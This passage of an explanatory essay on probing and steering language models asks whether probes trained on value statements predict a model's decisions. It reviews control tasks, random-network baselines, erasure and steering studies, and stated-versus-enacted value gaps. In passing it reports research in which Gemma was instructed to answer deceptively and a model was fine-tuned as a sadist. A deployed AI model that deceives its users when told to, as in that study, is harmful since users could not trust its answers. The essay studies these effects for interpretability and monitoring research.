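Without the activation, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b and converts it into a probability. The two "yes" rows get the scores b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), and the two "no" rows get b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂), so the scores in each class average b. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around b can only increase the average loss. The best linear probe therefore sets both weights and b to zero and outputs a probability of 50% for every row. Its loss is 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

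AUC gives the same verdict. Both classes are symmetric around b, so every linear direction has an AUC of exactly 0.5. (A well-placed threshold can still get three of the four rows right, so accuracy may look better than the AUC.)

Now let V include probes that can multiply the two entries. The score s = k·h₁h₂ separates the classes perfectly, and its loss approaches zero as k grows. H_V(Y | X) is then 0, so the usable information is 1 bit, although the activations and the decisions have not changed.

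For a transferred probe, V contains only one frozen function and the option of ignoring the activation. Adding functions to V can lower H_V(Y | X) but never raise it, so a failure in a small family doesn't show that a larger one would fail too. A researcher who wants to claim more has to enlarge the family and test again. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this with small models trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. In one group of models, linear probes scored only 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers of a Transformer, and probes with a hidden layer scored no better (0.525 and 0.517). The restriction to linear probes therefore probably didn't cause the null result, though other families remain untested.

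### Why researchers choose simple decoders

Neuroscientists have a good reply to this view, which is that a simple decoder is useful because it can fail. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the problem of "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but this doesn't mean that the retina recognises objects. The format of the information changes between the retina and later visual areas, and only a limited decoder is sensitive to format.

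Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, accept that a linear decoder may miss information in a more complex format. They also see this narrow focus as a strength, because success provides a clue about the format. If a linear decoder works, a single downstream neuron with enough inputs could read the same information, which neuroscientists then call "explicit". By the same reasoning, if a well-trained linear decoder fails, the information is probably not explicit at that stage. On this view, a failed probe does reveal how accessible the value is in the model.

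How much a failed probe shows about a model depends on which part of the network uses the activations next. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same form as the component that would use the information. At the last layer of a language model, that component is essentially a linear map from activations to word scores, so a linear probe is a close match. The result for Cloe is therefore more informative than it first appears. Its final activations may still encode the answers in a complicated way, but a linear output layer probably couldn't use them.

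At earlier layers, the next component is usually non-linear, and Ivanova and colleagues warn that a linear probe is a poor stand-in for such a component. In the bonus example, two artificial neurons can recover what every linear probe misses. The neuron max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both entries are +1, and max(0, −h₁ − h₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both are −1. Their sum is 1 when the model picks the even split and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe one layer later would succeed.

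A defender of linear probes may appeal to the hypothesis that language models generally store concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some are. A failed linear probe shows that a concept is absent only if the strong form is true, and it has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form has much more support but leaves open whether fairness is one of the linear features.

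The reply about accessibility partly supports the separate-mechanisms view. If a transferred probe has an AUC near 0.5 on decisions, a component that reads the activations along the same direction w would receive a useful signal from statements, but no signal that on its own separates one choice from the other. If the model's statements depend on such a component, its decisions probably do not depend on it in the same way.

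The failure supports a claim about one linear format at one layer and token, which is still far from showing that statements and decisions use separate mechanisms. The model may not read the component along w at all, and no accuracy score can settle whether it does. The component may also contribute to decisions in combination with others, just as h₁ and h₂ predict the choice together but not separately. And even if statements and decisions use different directions at layer 20, the model may have computed both from a single encoding of fairness at layer 10.

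### Successes that prove too little

Despite the asymmetry, researchers cannot trust every successful probe. A success proves that a decoder exists, but a decoder can exist even if the model has learned nothing about the value.

The probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

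| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points better on real tags but 21.6 points better on meaningless ones. Allowing a wider range of decoders therefore makes a failure more informative but a success less informative.

Pimentel and colleagues object to using selectivity to choose probes. They argue that if the aim is to measure information, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, and that there is no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. But a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned needs some way to separate that from what the probe has learned. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control tasks and using the simplest probe that works.

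The control has to account for any shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by 0.284 AUC on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

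Like sensitivity to warmth, memorisation can explain why a probe fails to transfer from statements to decisions, if the test statements reuse the topics or templates of the training statements. Memorisation is less of a concern when the transfer succeeds, because the probe wasn't trained on the decisions' labels and can't have memorised them.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) show in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods for interpreting neural networks, including probes, can produce plausible findings even in networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures.

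They propose to compare each probe with probes trained on randomised copies of the same network. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues compared BERT with 100 random copies of it, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01. They first trained linear probes on BERT's activations for 1,000 sentences to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies.

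Random layers can do this well because they still give different inputs different activations, which is the data-processing result again. A probe can therefore learn to tell a review that contains "terrible" from one that contains "wonderful", even if the network has learned nothing. The comparison separates what the network computes from what was already in the words. Méloux and colleagues stress that it does not show that the trained layers lack the information.

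A probe can do better on a trained network than on one with randomised layers. Méloux and colleagues used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference was far beyond chance. The model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contain, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

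Researchers could run the same check on a transferred value probe. They would pass the statements and the decision prompts through copies of the model with randomised layers, train a probe on the statements in each copy, and test it against the original model's choices. If these probes matched the AUC of the original probe, the transfer could simply reflect vocabulary shared by the statements and the decision prompts.

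## The view that only use in decisions settles the question

Even a probe that passes all of these controls shows only that an outside observer can read a value from the model's activations, and the model may never use that information. According to a third view, the question is whether the decision depends on the representation, which no transfer score can settle. A probe trained on statements about fairness may predict the bonus decisions even if they depend on other factors that tend to go along with fairness. It may also fail when the decisions depend on the same encoding in a way that it misses. To find out, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the decision changes.

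### Removing a property from a model

The test by removal goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, erasing the property from its activations should make the model worse at that task. They tried this on BERT, whose task is to predict words, by erasing grammatical properties such as parts of speech.

They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted its direction from the activations. They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

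| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily find where phrases begin, but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, although six properties are too few to detect anything but a strong correlation.

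In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. A model may therefore use a property a little in one context and not at all in another, even if a probe finds it equally well in both.

Elazar and colleagues apply the test only where a probe succeeds, because they hold that a model cannot use information if a probe for it scores at chance. This claim is too strong for linear probes. In the earlier example with two entries, every linear probe failed even though two artificial neurons could recover the choice.

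### Grades of evidence

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define three grades of evidence that a model represents a feature:

- *Weak decodability* means that a linear probe is accurate on new examples of the kind it was trained on.
- *Strong decodability* means that the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when researchers change the part of the input on which the feature depends.
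- *Steerability* means that if researchers shift the activations until the probe reads a different value, the model acts as it would if the input had really changed.

Suppose a real change to the input would move the feature from ζ to ζ′. The steered activation is then

h + ((ζ′ − ζ) / ‖w‖²) w,

which moves the probe's score by exactly ζ′ − ζ. The test compares the model's actions after this edit with its actions on the changed input. That is stricter than checking whether steering has any effect at all.

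Bhardwaj and colleagues studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They probed it for task progress, measured as the share of time remaining. A probe at the first layer explained 95% of the variation in progress, but its readings hardly changed when the researchers replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction. It had probably learned to read progress from the images alone. Another probe, trained at layer 10 on examples that included swapped instructions, did respond to the swap, though it explained only 33% of the variation under the original instructions.

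To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first-layer activations forward by the equivalent of 20% of the task. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from that later point. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable, but they acknowledge that they tried only one direction at one layer and one strength. That direction also came from the layer where the probe's output had not depended on the instruction, so the result is little evidence about the better probe at layer 10.

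Testing a probe trained on statements on decisions resembles the test for strong decodability, because the probe is applied to new inputs without retraining. But that test changes a single factor by swapping one noun, while moving from a questionnaire to a decision changes nearly everything about the prompt, so a failure is harder to explain.

### Models that pick the worse action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can represent something relevant to a decision and not act on it. The paper uses "value" to mean the expected return of an action, or how well things are likely to go after the model takes it, not a moral value.

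They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In the first, the model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid. It discovers obstacles only in neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The second, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The model receives a shopping instruction, searches and clicks for up to 15 steps, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits the instruction. The models often got caught in loops. Qwen2.5-7B did so on 81.2% of the grids and reached the goal on only 12.6%.

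To train a probe, Luo and colleagues needed a value for each action. On the grid, they used the length of the shortest path to the goal after each move, treating unseen cells as free. A linear probe predicted this length for all four moves from the last token of the prompt. The shop has no map, so they let the model continue 40 times from each product it might click on and averaged the rewards. A linear classifier then used the activations for two products to predict which had the higher average. All activations came from the prompt, before the model began its answer.

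Two simple rules served as baselines for the probes. One ranks moves by their distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. The grid probe still ranked moves correctly when the model needed a detour and this rule pointed the wrong way. The other ranks products by how closely their wording matches the instruction, which is already a good strategy for shopping.

The table shows how often the probe and the model's choice were right in the same situations.

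| Environment and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

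The difference between the two middle columns is the difference between the probe's accuracy and the model's. On its own, it shows only that the probe is better at finding good actions. It is more informative that the probe did about as well where the model chose badly as where it chose well. On the grid, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B was right in 99.5% of the situations where the model chose badly and 95.7% of those where it chose well. If the model's bad choices came from misjudging the values, the probe should have done worse in those situations.

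In the shop, the probes identified the better product in 80–84% of cases but can have agreed with the model's choice in at most 51%, so they predicted choices about as poorly as the bonus probe, which scored 52%. This cannot be a failure of transfer, because Luo and colleagues trained the probes on decision prompts. Part of the disagreement may come from how they selected cases. They kept only situations where the model clicked on different products across repeated samples, and such inconsistent choices are hard to predict by any method.

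This suggests a possible explanation for the bonus probe's failure on decisions. The model may represent which split is fair in the same way when it talks and when it chooses, but base its choice on something else.

### Moving activations the way they naturally move

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models act on the values. They first edited along the probe's direction, by the amount the probe implied for a desired change in values. This hardly affected the models' preferences at any layer. Larger edits along the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

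They then estimated how activations move when values change naturally. On the grid, they ran each prompt twice, with one cell marked as an obstacle in one version and as free in the other. This gave a change in the decoded values, Δv, and a change in activations, Δh, for each pair. In the shop, they compared two products on the same page. They fitted a matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖Δh − B Δv‖²,

plus a penalty on large entries. To steer the model, they chose a desired change in values, multiplied it by B and added the result to the activations. Luo and colleagues call this method Natural Value Transport. It moved preferences towards the better action more consistently than the probe's direction did, especially in later layers. Random directions and shuffled versions of the learned edits did not reproduce the pattern, even at the same size.

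When the researchers used the probe to pick an action and the learned edit to promote it, results improved for every model in both environments. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. On the grid, they also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the best valid move, which may account for some of the gain.

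A small example shows why a perfect probe can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose the two entries of an activation are

h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n,

where v is the value and n is unrelated variation. The best linear probe computes h₁ − h₂, because this cancels n and leaves v. The smallest edit that raises its score by 1 adds ½ to h₁ and subtracts ½ from h₂. But when v itself rises by 1, h₁ rises by 1 and h₂ does not change. If the next layer computes h₁ + h₂, the natural change raises its result by 1 and the edit by 0. The model uses v, but steering along the probe has no effect.

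*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction that is best for reading a concept a filter, and the direction in which activations move when the concept changes a pattern. If Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two groups and Σ is the covariance within the groups, the best linear filter under standard assumptions is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ,

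while the pattern is Δμ itself. The two coincide if activations vary equally in all directions, which they generally do not.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between a filter and the pattern for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the pattern than the best direction for reading was.

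A null result from steering along a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a value. The evidence is stronger if steering along the difference between group averages, or applying an edit learned from natural changes, also has no effect.

However, success with natural changes does not prove that the model normally bases its choice on the value. Marking a cell as an obstacle lowers the value of moving there, but it also affects whether the model is about to move there. An edit in a late layer may therefore change the action directly rather than through the value. Luo and colleagues note that value may not be the only thing that differs inside the model between the two versions of a prompt.

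### Features that move the probe and features that move the model

A probe's direction can also mix parts the model uses with parts it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They had the model label statements "True" or "False" and instructed it to answer deceptively.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked these features once by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to it. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance.

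Tiwari and colleagues then deleted 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Deleted from the activations | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading more than the shared features did, but they changed the model's answers less. A larger set of 54 shared features flipped 27% of the answers.

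The study's title overstates its results, because deleting the probe's whole direction changed more answers than any intervention listed below it in the table. The experiment, which covered one layer of one model, shows that a probe's largest geometric components are a poor guide to what drives the model, but it doesn't show that the probe reads something irrelevant. Almost all the changes were also in one direction. In one run, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The shared features may therefore support the answer "True" without controlling whether the model answers honestly.

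### Interventions that fail for their own reasons

If an intervention has no effect, the cause may lie in the intervention. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small edit v into a product of three factors:

effect ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the edit's change to the model's word scores, and r marks the words that express the concept. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor is small if later layers barely respond to the direction. The second is small if the concept is either very unlikely to appear in the current context or already certain to appear. The third is small if the edit promotes the wrong words, and negative if the edit suppresses the concept.

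One small factor is enough to produce a null result. Across 50 concepts in four models, low values of the first factor reduced the effect by 84%, and low values of the second reduced it by 95%. The best direction for a concept also varied between contexts. A fairness direction might therefore change a model's statements but not its bonus decisions simply because the model is already nearly certain to answer "friend" in the second prompt.

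Real studies run into these problems:

- *The dose may be too small.* In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), one set of edits reached at most 8.6% of the typical size of an activation and had no ordered effect. The model also gave no truthful answers to begin with, so the test could only have detected an increase.
- *The layer may be wrong.* In the preference experiments by Gilg and colleagues, steering worked best at layer 23 and the probe generalised best at layer 32.
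- *The edit may not work on anything.* *Representation Without Control* tests whether Gemma-3-4B takes different risks after gains and losses that are final than after ones that exist only on paper. A direction for this distinction worked on new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's bets. As a positive control, the researchers checked whether steering changed how the model classified the same scenarios. The share it called final rose only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and its accuracy stayed near 50%.

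The last result could mean that the model represents the distinction without using it to place bets, or that the edit was too weak to change anything that depends on the distinction. If steering had clearly changed the classifications but not the bets, the first explanation would be much more likely.

It is hard to remove a property completely without changing others. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured whether edits to BERT fully changed the intended property and left another one alone. No method did both reliably at every layer, and methods that erase a property were far less reliable than those that replace it with its opposite. Good performance after a removal may therefore mean that the property survived, while poor performance may mean that the removal damaged something else.

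### Interventions that create an effect

A positive result can also mislead, because editing a direction can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a tiny network. One unit varies with the input but has no influence on the output, and a second could influence the output but is always zero. A direction that combines the two separates the inputs because of the first unit. Copying the activation along this direction from one run into another makes the second unit nonzero, which changes the output. The network normally computes its answer through a third unit, which the edit doesn't touch.

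In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. An edit may also succeed through an unintended cue. For example, the task instructions that Kocielnik and colleagues used for steering worked largely through words about quantity.

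One safeguard is to compare the edit with a natural replacement. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copy the whole activation from one run into another. This involves no training, so it shows what the network itself produces at that point. In six small models, editing along a single learned direction just before the output changed the answer in a sentiment task 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the whole activation did. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole replacement instead of maximising its own.

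In the bonus example, a researcher could take the whole activation from a prompt where the model divides the money evenly and copy it into a prompt where the model favours the friend. If copying the activation barely changes the decision but adding a fairness vector reverses it, the vector has probably created an effect that the model does not normally produce. If both interventions change the decision to a similar degree, it is more plausible that the decision depends on the vector's direction.

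### Common ground with the other two views

Both this view and the separate-mechanisms view allow that stating and deciding may rest on different computations, and that a well-controlled failure of transfer is a good reason to look for them. They differ on how much evidence is enough to conclude that the computations are different. On this view, researchers would still have to show that changing the encoding behind the statements does not change the decisions, using an edit strong enough to matter and checking that other edits can change the decisions.

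Those who hold that only use in decisions settles the question must concede that the argument for regarding a failed probe as nearly uninformative also applies to interventions. A single edit that changes a choice shows that the choice can depend on the edited activations, but a null result covers only the directions, layers and strengths that the researchers tried.

The view also goes too far if it treats use in decisions as the only thing worth knowing about a signal. A monitor may work even if it reads a signal the model doesn't rely on. Bhardwaj and colleagues could not steer the robot through its progress signal, but they could use the signal to detect when disturbed camera images had thrown the robot off course, because the signal stalled when the robot did. Scored over whole episodes, their detector had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the better of two detectors trained on other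 kinds of disturbance.

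## Whether the two contexts measure the same value

All three views assume that the statements and the decisions concern the same value. But the fairness a model endorses and the fairness its choices express may be different quantities. If so, even a perfect probe for the first should predict the second only to the extent that the two are related. A weak relation between the two sets of labels would be enough to produce a low transfer score, even if the probe worked and the model didn't use separate mechanisms for statements and decisions.

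### How much transfer to expect

Suppose a researcher records three numbers for each of many prompts: S, how strongly the model endorses fairness; C, how fair its choice is; and P, the probe's score. The probe's score correlates with stated fairness at 0.9, and stated fairness correlates with the choices at 0.3. With all three on a standard scale,

P = 0.9 S + e,

where e is the probe's error. If e has nothing to do with the choices, the probe can predict them only through S, so the expected correlation is

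r(P, C) = r(P, S) · r(S, C) = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

A perfect probe would reach a correlation of 0.3. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the researcher divides both P and C at their medians, a correlation of r gives an accuracy of ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That is 59% for this probe and 60% for a perfect one, compared with 50% by chance. A researcher who hoped for accuracy close to the 95% on statements would call either result a failure, even though the probe did almost as well as the labels allowed.

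Without the assumption about the errors, the two correlations only restrict r(P, C) to the range from −0.15 to 0.69. For example, if the probe also responds to warmth, and the model makes fairer choices in warm conversations, the probe could score well above 0.27. The product is therefore a benchmark for the probe's score. A much higher score means the probe's direction carries information about the choices that the statements lack, and a much lower score is a failure that still needs an explanation.

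The bonus probe's accuracy of 52% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A difference between stated and enacted fairness could explain a correlation this low on its own only if the two were almost unrelated.

### What goes into a low correlation

The figure of 0.3 is close to a result in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Besides the questionnaire, the study gave ten models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts, most of them requests for advice. Each question had four options, and each option expressed a different one of the ten values in Schwartz's theory. Each model had two profiles, its ratings of the ten values and how often it chose each one. The two profiles correlated at 0.32 on average for the models and at 0.41 for 47 human participants.

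These correlations are across ten values, not across prompts, so they show whether the values a model rates highly are also the ones it favours overall, but not whether a model that endorses fairness more strongly in one scenario is more likely to choose fairly in that scenario, which is what the formula requires. They are also imprecise, since with only ten points a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models hardly narrows that interval, because their choice profiles were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. The average human profile also correlated with the models' choices at 0.99, so the choices may have depended largely on which options were good advice, regardless of who was choosing.

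Measurement error lowers a correlation too. The reliability ρ of a measure is how well it correlates with an equally good second measure of the same quantity. In the standard model of measurement error,

observed r = true r × √(ρ_S · ρ_C).

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3. Language models' statements can be about this unreliable. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) discusses an experiment by Ren and colleagues. In it, 42 models rated how happy a conversation had made them, and separately said which of two conversations had made them happier. Both kinds of report were about the same supposed feeling, but they correlated at only 0.47 on average.

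Williams also distinguishes preferring an outcome from judging it valuable, and both from representing what a character would feel. Experiments of this kind can confuse these states. A probe trained on statements about fairness may detect the model's judgement that fairness is good, while the bonus decision depends on what the model prefers.

The answers a researcher allows can change the measured gap as much as anything in the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values in two ways for each of 24 models. They based the stated ranking on the models' comparisons of pairs of values in the abstract, and the enacted ranking on the models' choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. In some runs the models had to pick a side, while in others they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". The rankings left out these neutral answers.

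When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. Allowing neutral answers only when measuring stated values raised the correlation markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. Mahajan and colleagues think the neutral answers filtered out weak preferences. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them. But some models gave so many neutral answers that their rankings were based on only a few choices, so these low correlations are weak evidence that stated and enacted values differ.

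If these correlations applied to single prompts, the expected transfer of the 0.9 probe on Llama-3.1-405B would rise from 0.18 to 0.63, with no change in the model or its decisions. The rule for neutral answers also affects what the probe learns. If the model has to pick a side, some labels record a preference where it would otherwise have answered neutrally. Dropping the neutral answers gives cleaner labels, but the probe is then trained only on strong preferences, while many of the decisions may involve weak ones.

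The attribute a model says mattered most can differ from the one its choices suggest, even when those choices are largely predictable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a logistic regression to one set of choices, then used its weights to infer which attribute contributed most to each choice in another set. The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices in the second set, but the attribute the models named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time.

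The regression itself may cause about half of the mismatches. It predicted the wrong option in 19.6% of cases, and in those cases the inferred attribute favours the option that the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. Even so, a probe that perfectly identified the attribute a model names would match the inferred attribute in only 61.0% of cases.

### A baseline from the evil persona

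Gilg and colleagues show how to account for such differences. They measured how closely two personas' preferences were related before interpreting how well a probe transferred between the personas.

To turn Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, which gives each task i a mean utility μᵢ and a spread σᵢ. In the standard form of this model, the probability of choosing task i over task j is

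P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)).

The fit finds the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. A task that the model picks over nearly every other gets a high utility, μ. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying all the utilities and spreads by the same positive factor, doesn't change the probabilities. These changes don't affect correlation either, so it is a suitable way to compare utilities from different fits.

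Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for the default assistant and six other personas, each created with a paragraph of instructions. One was a mathematician who hated open-ended tasks, and another was a man who enjoyed cruelty for its own sake. They trained a probe on only the assistant's utilities, using activations at the end of the user's message, and applied it to all seven.

For the evil persona, the baseline for the probe's score of +0.243 is −0.146, the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the persona's. Multiplying this correlation by the probe's accuracy on the assistant, as in the fairness example, gives a similar baseline of about −0.13 (0.87 × −0.146).

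The probe predicts the evil persona's utilities poorly. Its correlation with them is 0.243, compared with 0.87 for the assistant's, and accounts for only about 6% of their variation. But the correlation is positive, while the baseline's is negative, which suggests that the evil persona represents its preferences partly along the same direction as the assistant does.

The wording of the prompts could explain the change of sign. Gilg and colleagues tested this with harmful tasks and benign versions of the same tasks, each followed by a response that carried out the request. The probe scored the benign versions higher by 4.52 on average with the default assistant, and the harmful versions higher by 1.15 with the evil persona. They also trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a conversation is about. This probe scored the benign versions higher in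 both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01, so a general representation of the text did not reproduce the reversal. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only after the response. In Qwen-3.5-122B, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the difference shrank without changing sign.

The assistant's direction could also steer the other personas' choices. Averaged over the six personas, the model chose the steered task in about 5% of runs at the lowest steering strength and about 95% at the highest. Steering made the evil persona choose benign tasks, which counts against the idea that the direction just makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

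Gilg and colleagues stress that transfer is imperfect. Among the six non-default personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the preferences of the persona it was applied to, but at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. Transfer was close to zero when they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist instead of prompting it. The assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 on the assistant's. These scores should also be compared with a baseline. The sadist favoured harmful requests and ranked maths lowest, roughly the reverse of the assistant, so a probe that just repeated the assistant's preferences would also score below zero on the sadist's.

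It is also unclear how much the model normally relies on the direction. When Gilg and colleagues deleted it from the activations, 98–99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, while deleting a random direction left only 75–96% unchanged. In a small test on Qwen-3.5-122B, steering had almost no effect, although the probe predicted that model's preferences better than Gemma's. Williams considers the study the strongest evidence so far that a language model compares options on a common internal scale, but takes the deletion result to mean that the direction is at most part of the mechanism.

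A researcher could adapt this comparison from personas to statements and choices by having the model both rate the even split of the bonus and choose a split in each scenario. The correlation between the ratings and the choices would be the baseline for a probe trained on the ratings.

### Successes that may only detect a topic

A probe can also pass a transfer test without measuring the value that determines the model's decisions. Statements and behaviour may correlate because both depend on a third quantity. Ren and colleagues let models end conversations, and the models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation that they reported made them less happy. Williams points out that a judgement about which topics are appropriate could explain both the reports and the decisions to end conversations.

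Zhang and colleagues' probes responded to the matching value in written reasoning about decisions, but they may have detected only the topic. The researchers gave each model a story and told it to analyse the story "only from the perspective of human-value", so the model was not making a choice. If the story concerns equality, the analysis will probably discuss equality. The training texts were similar, since GPT-4o wrote sentences that had to include the value's name and the models explained what the sentences meant.

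Zhang and colleagues had three stronger models rate how relevant each value was to descriptions of events, and the ratings agreed well with the probe scores. This supports the claim that the probes detect relevance, which is not enough to predict a choice. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, four models identified the option that expressed a given value 88.7% of the time when asked to, so models can generally recognise a value in an option whether or not they would choose it. To test whether the equality probe detects more than the topic, researchers could present the same story many times and check whether the probe scores higher in the runs where the model chooses the equal option.

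The steering experiments come closer to testing decisions. Zhang and colleagues added each value's probe direction while the models read a scenario with two possible actions, then asked the models what they would do. Raising the steering strength made the models more likely to choose the action that expressed the value, and lowering it made them less likely to. Steering similarly affected whether they judged a story about concrete events to be related to the value.

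Steering may still produce some of these effects by making a topic more prominent. One story described a scientist whose work was "sustained not by courage" but by ego. Without steering, Qwen3-8B answered that the story was unrelated to courage. When the researchers steered it towards courage, it answered that the story was related, because the text mentions courage as a contrast.

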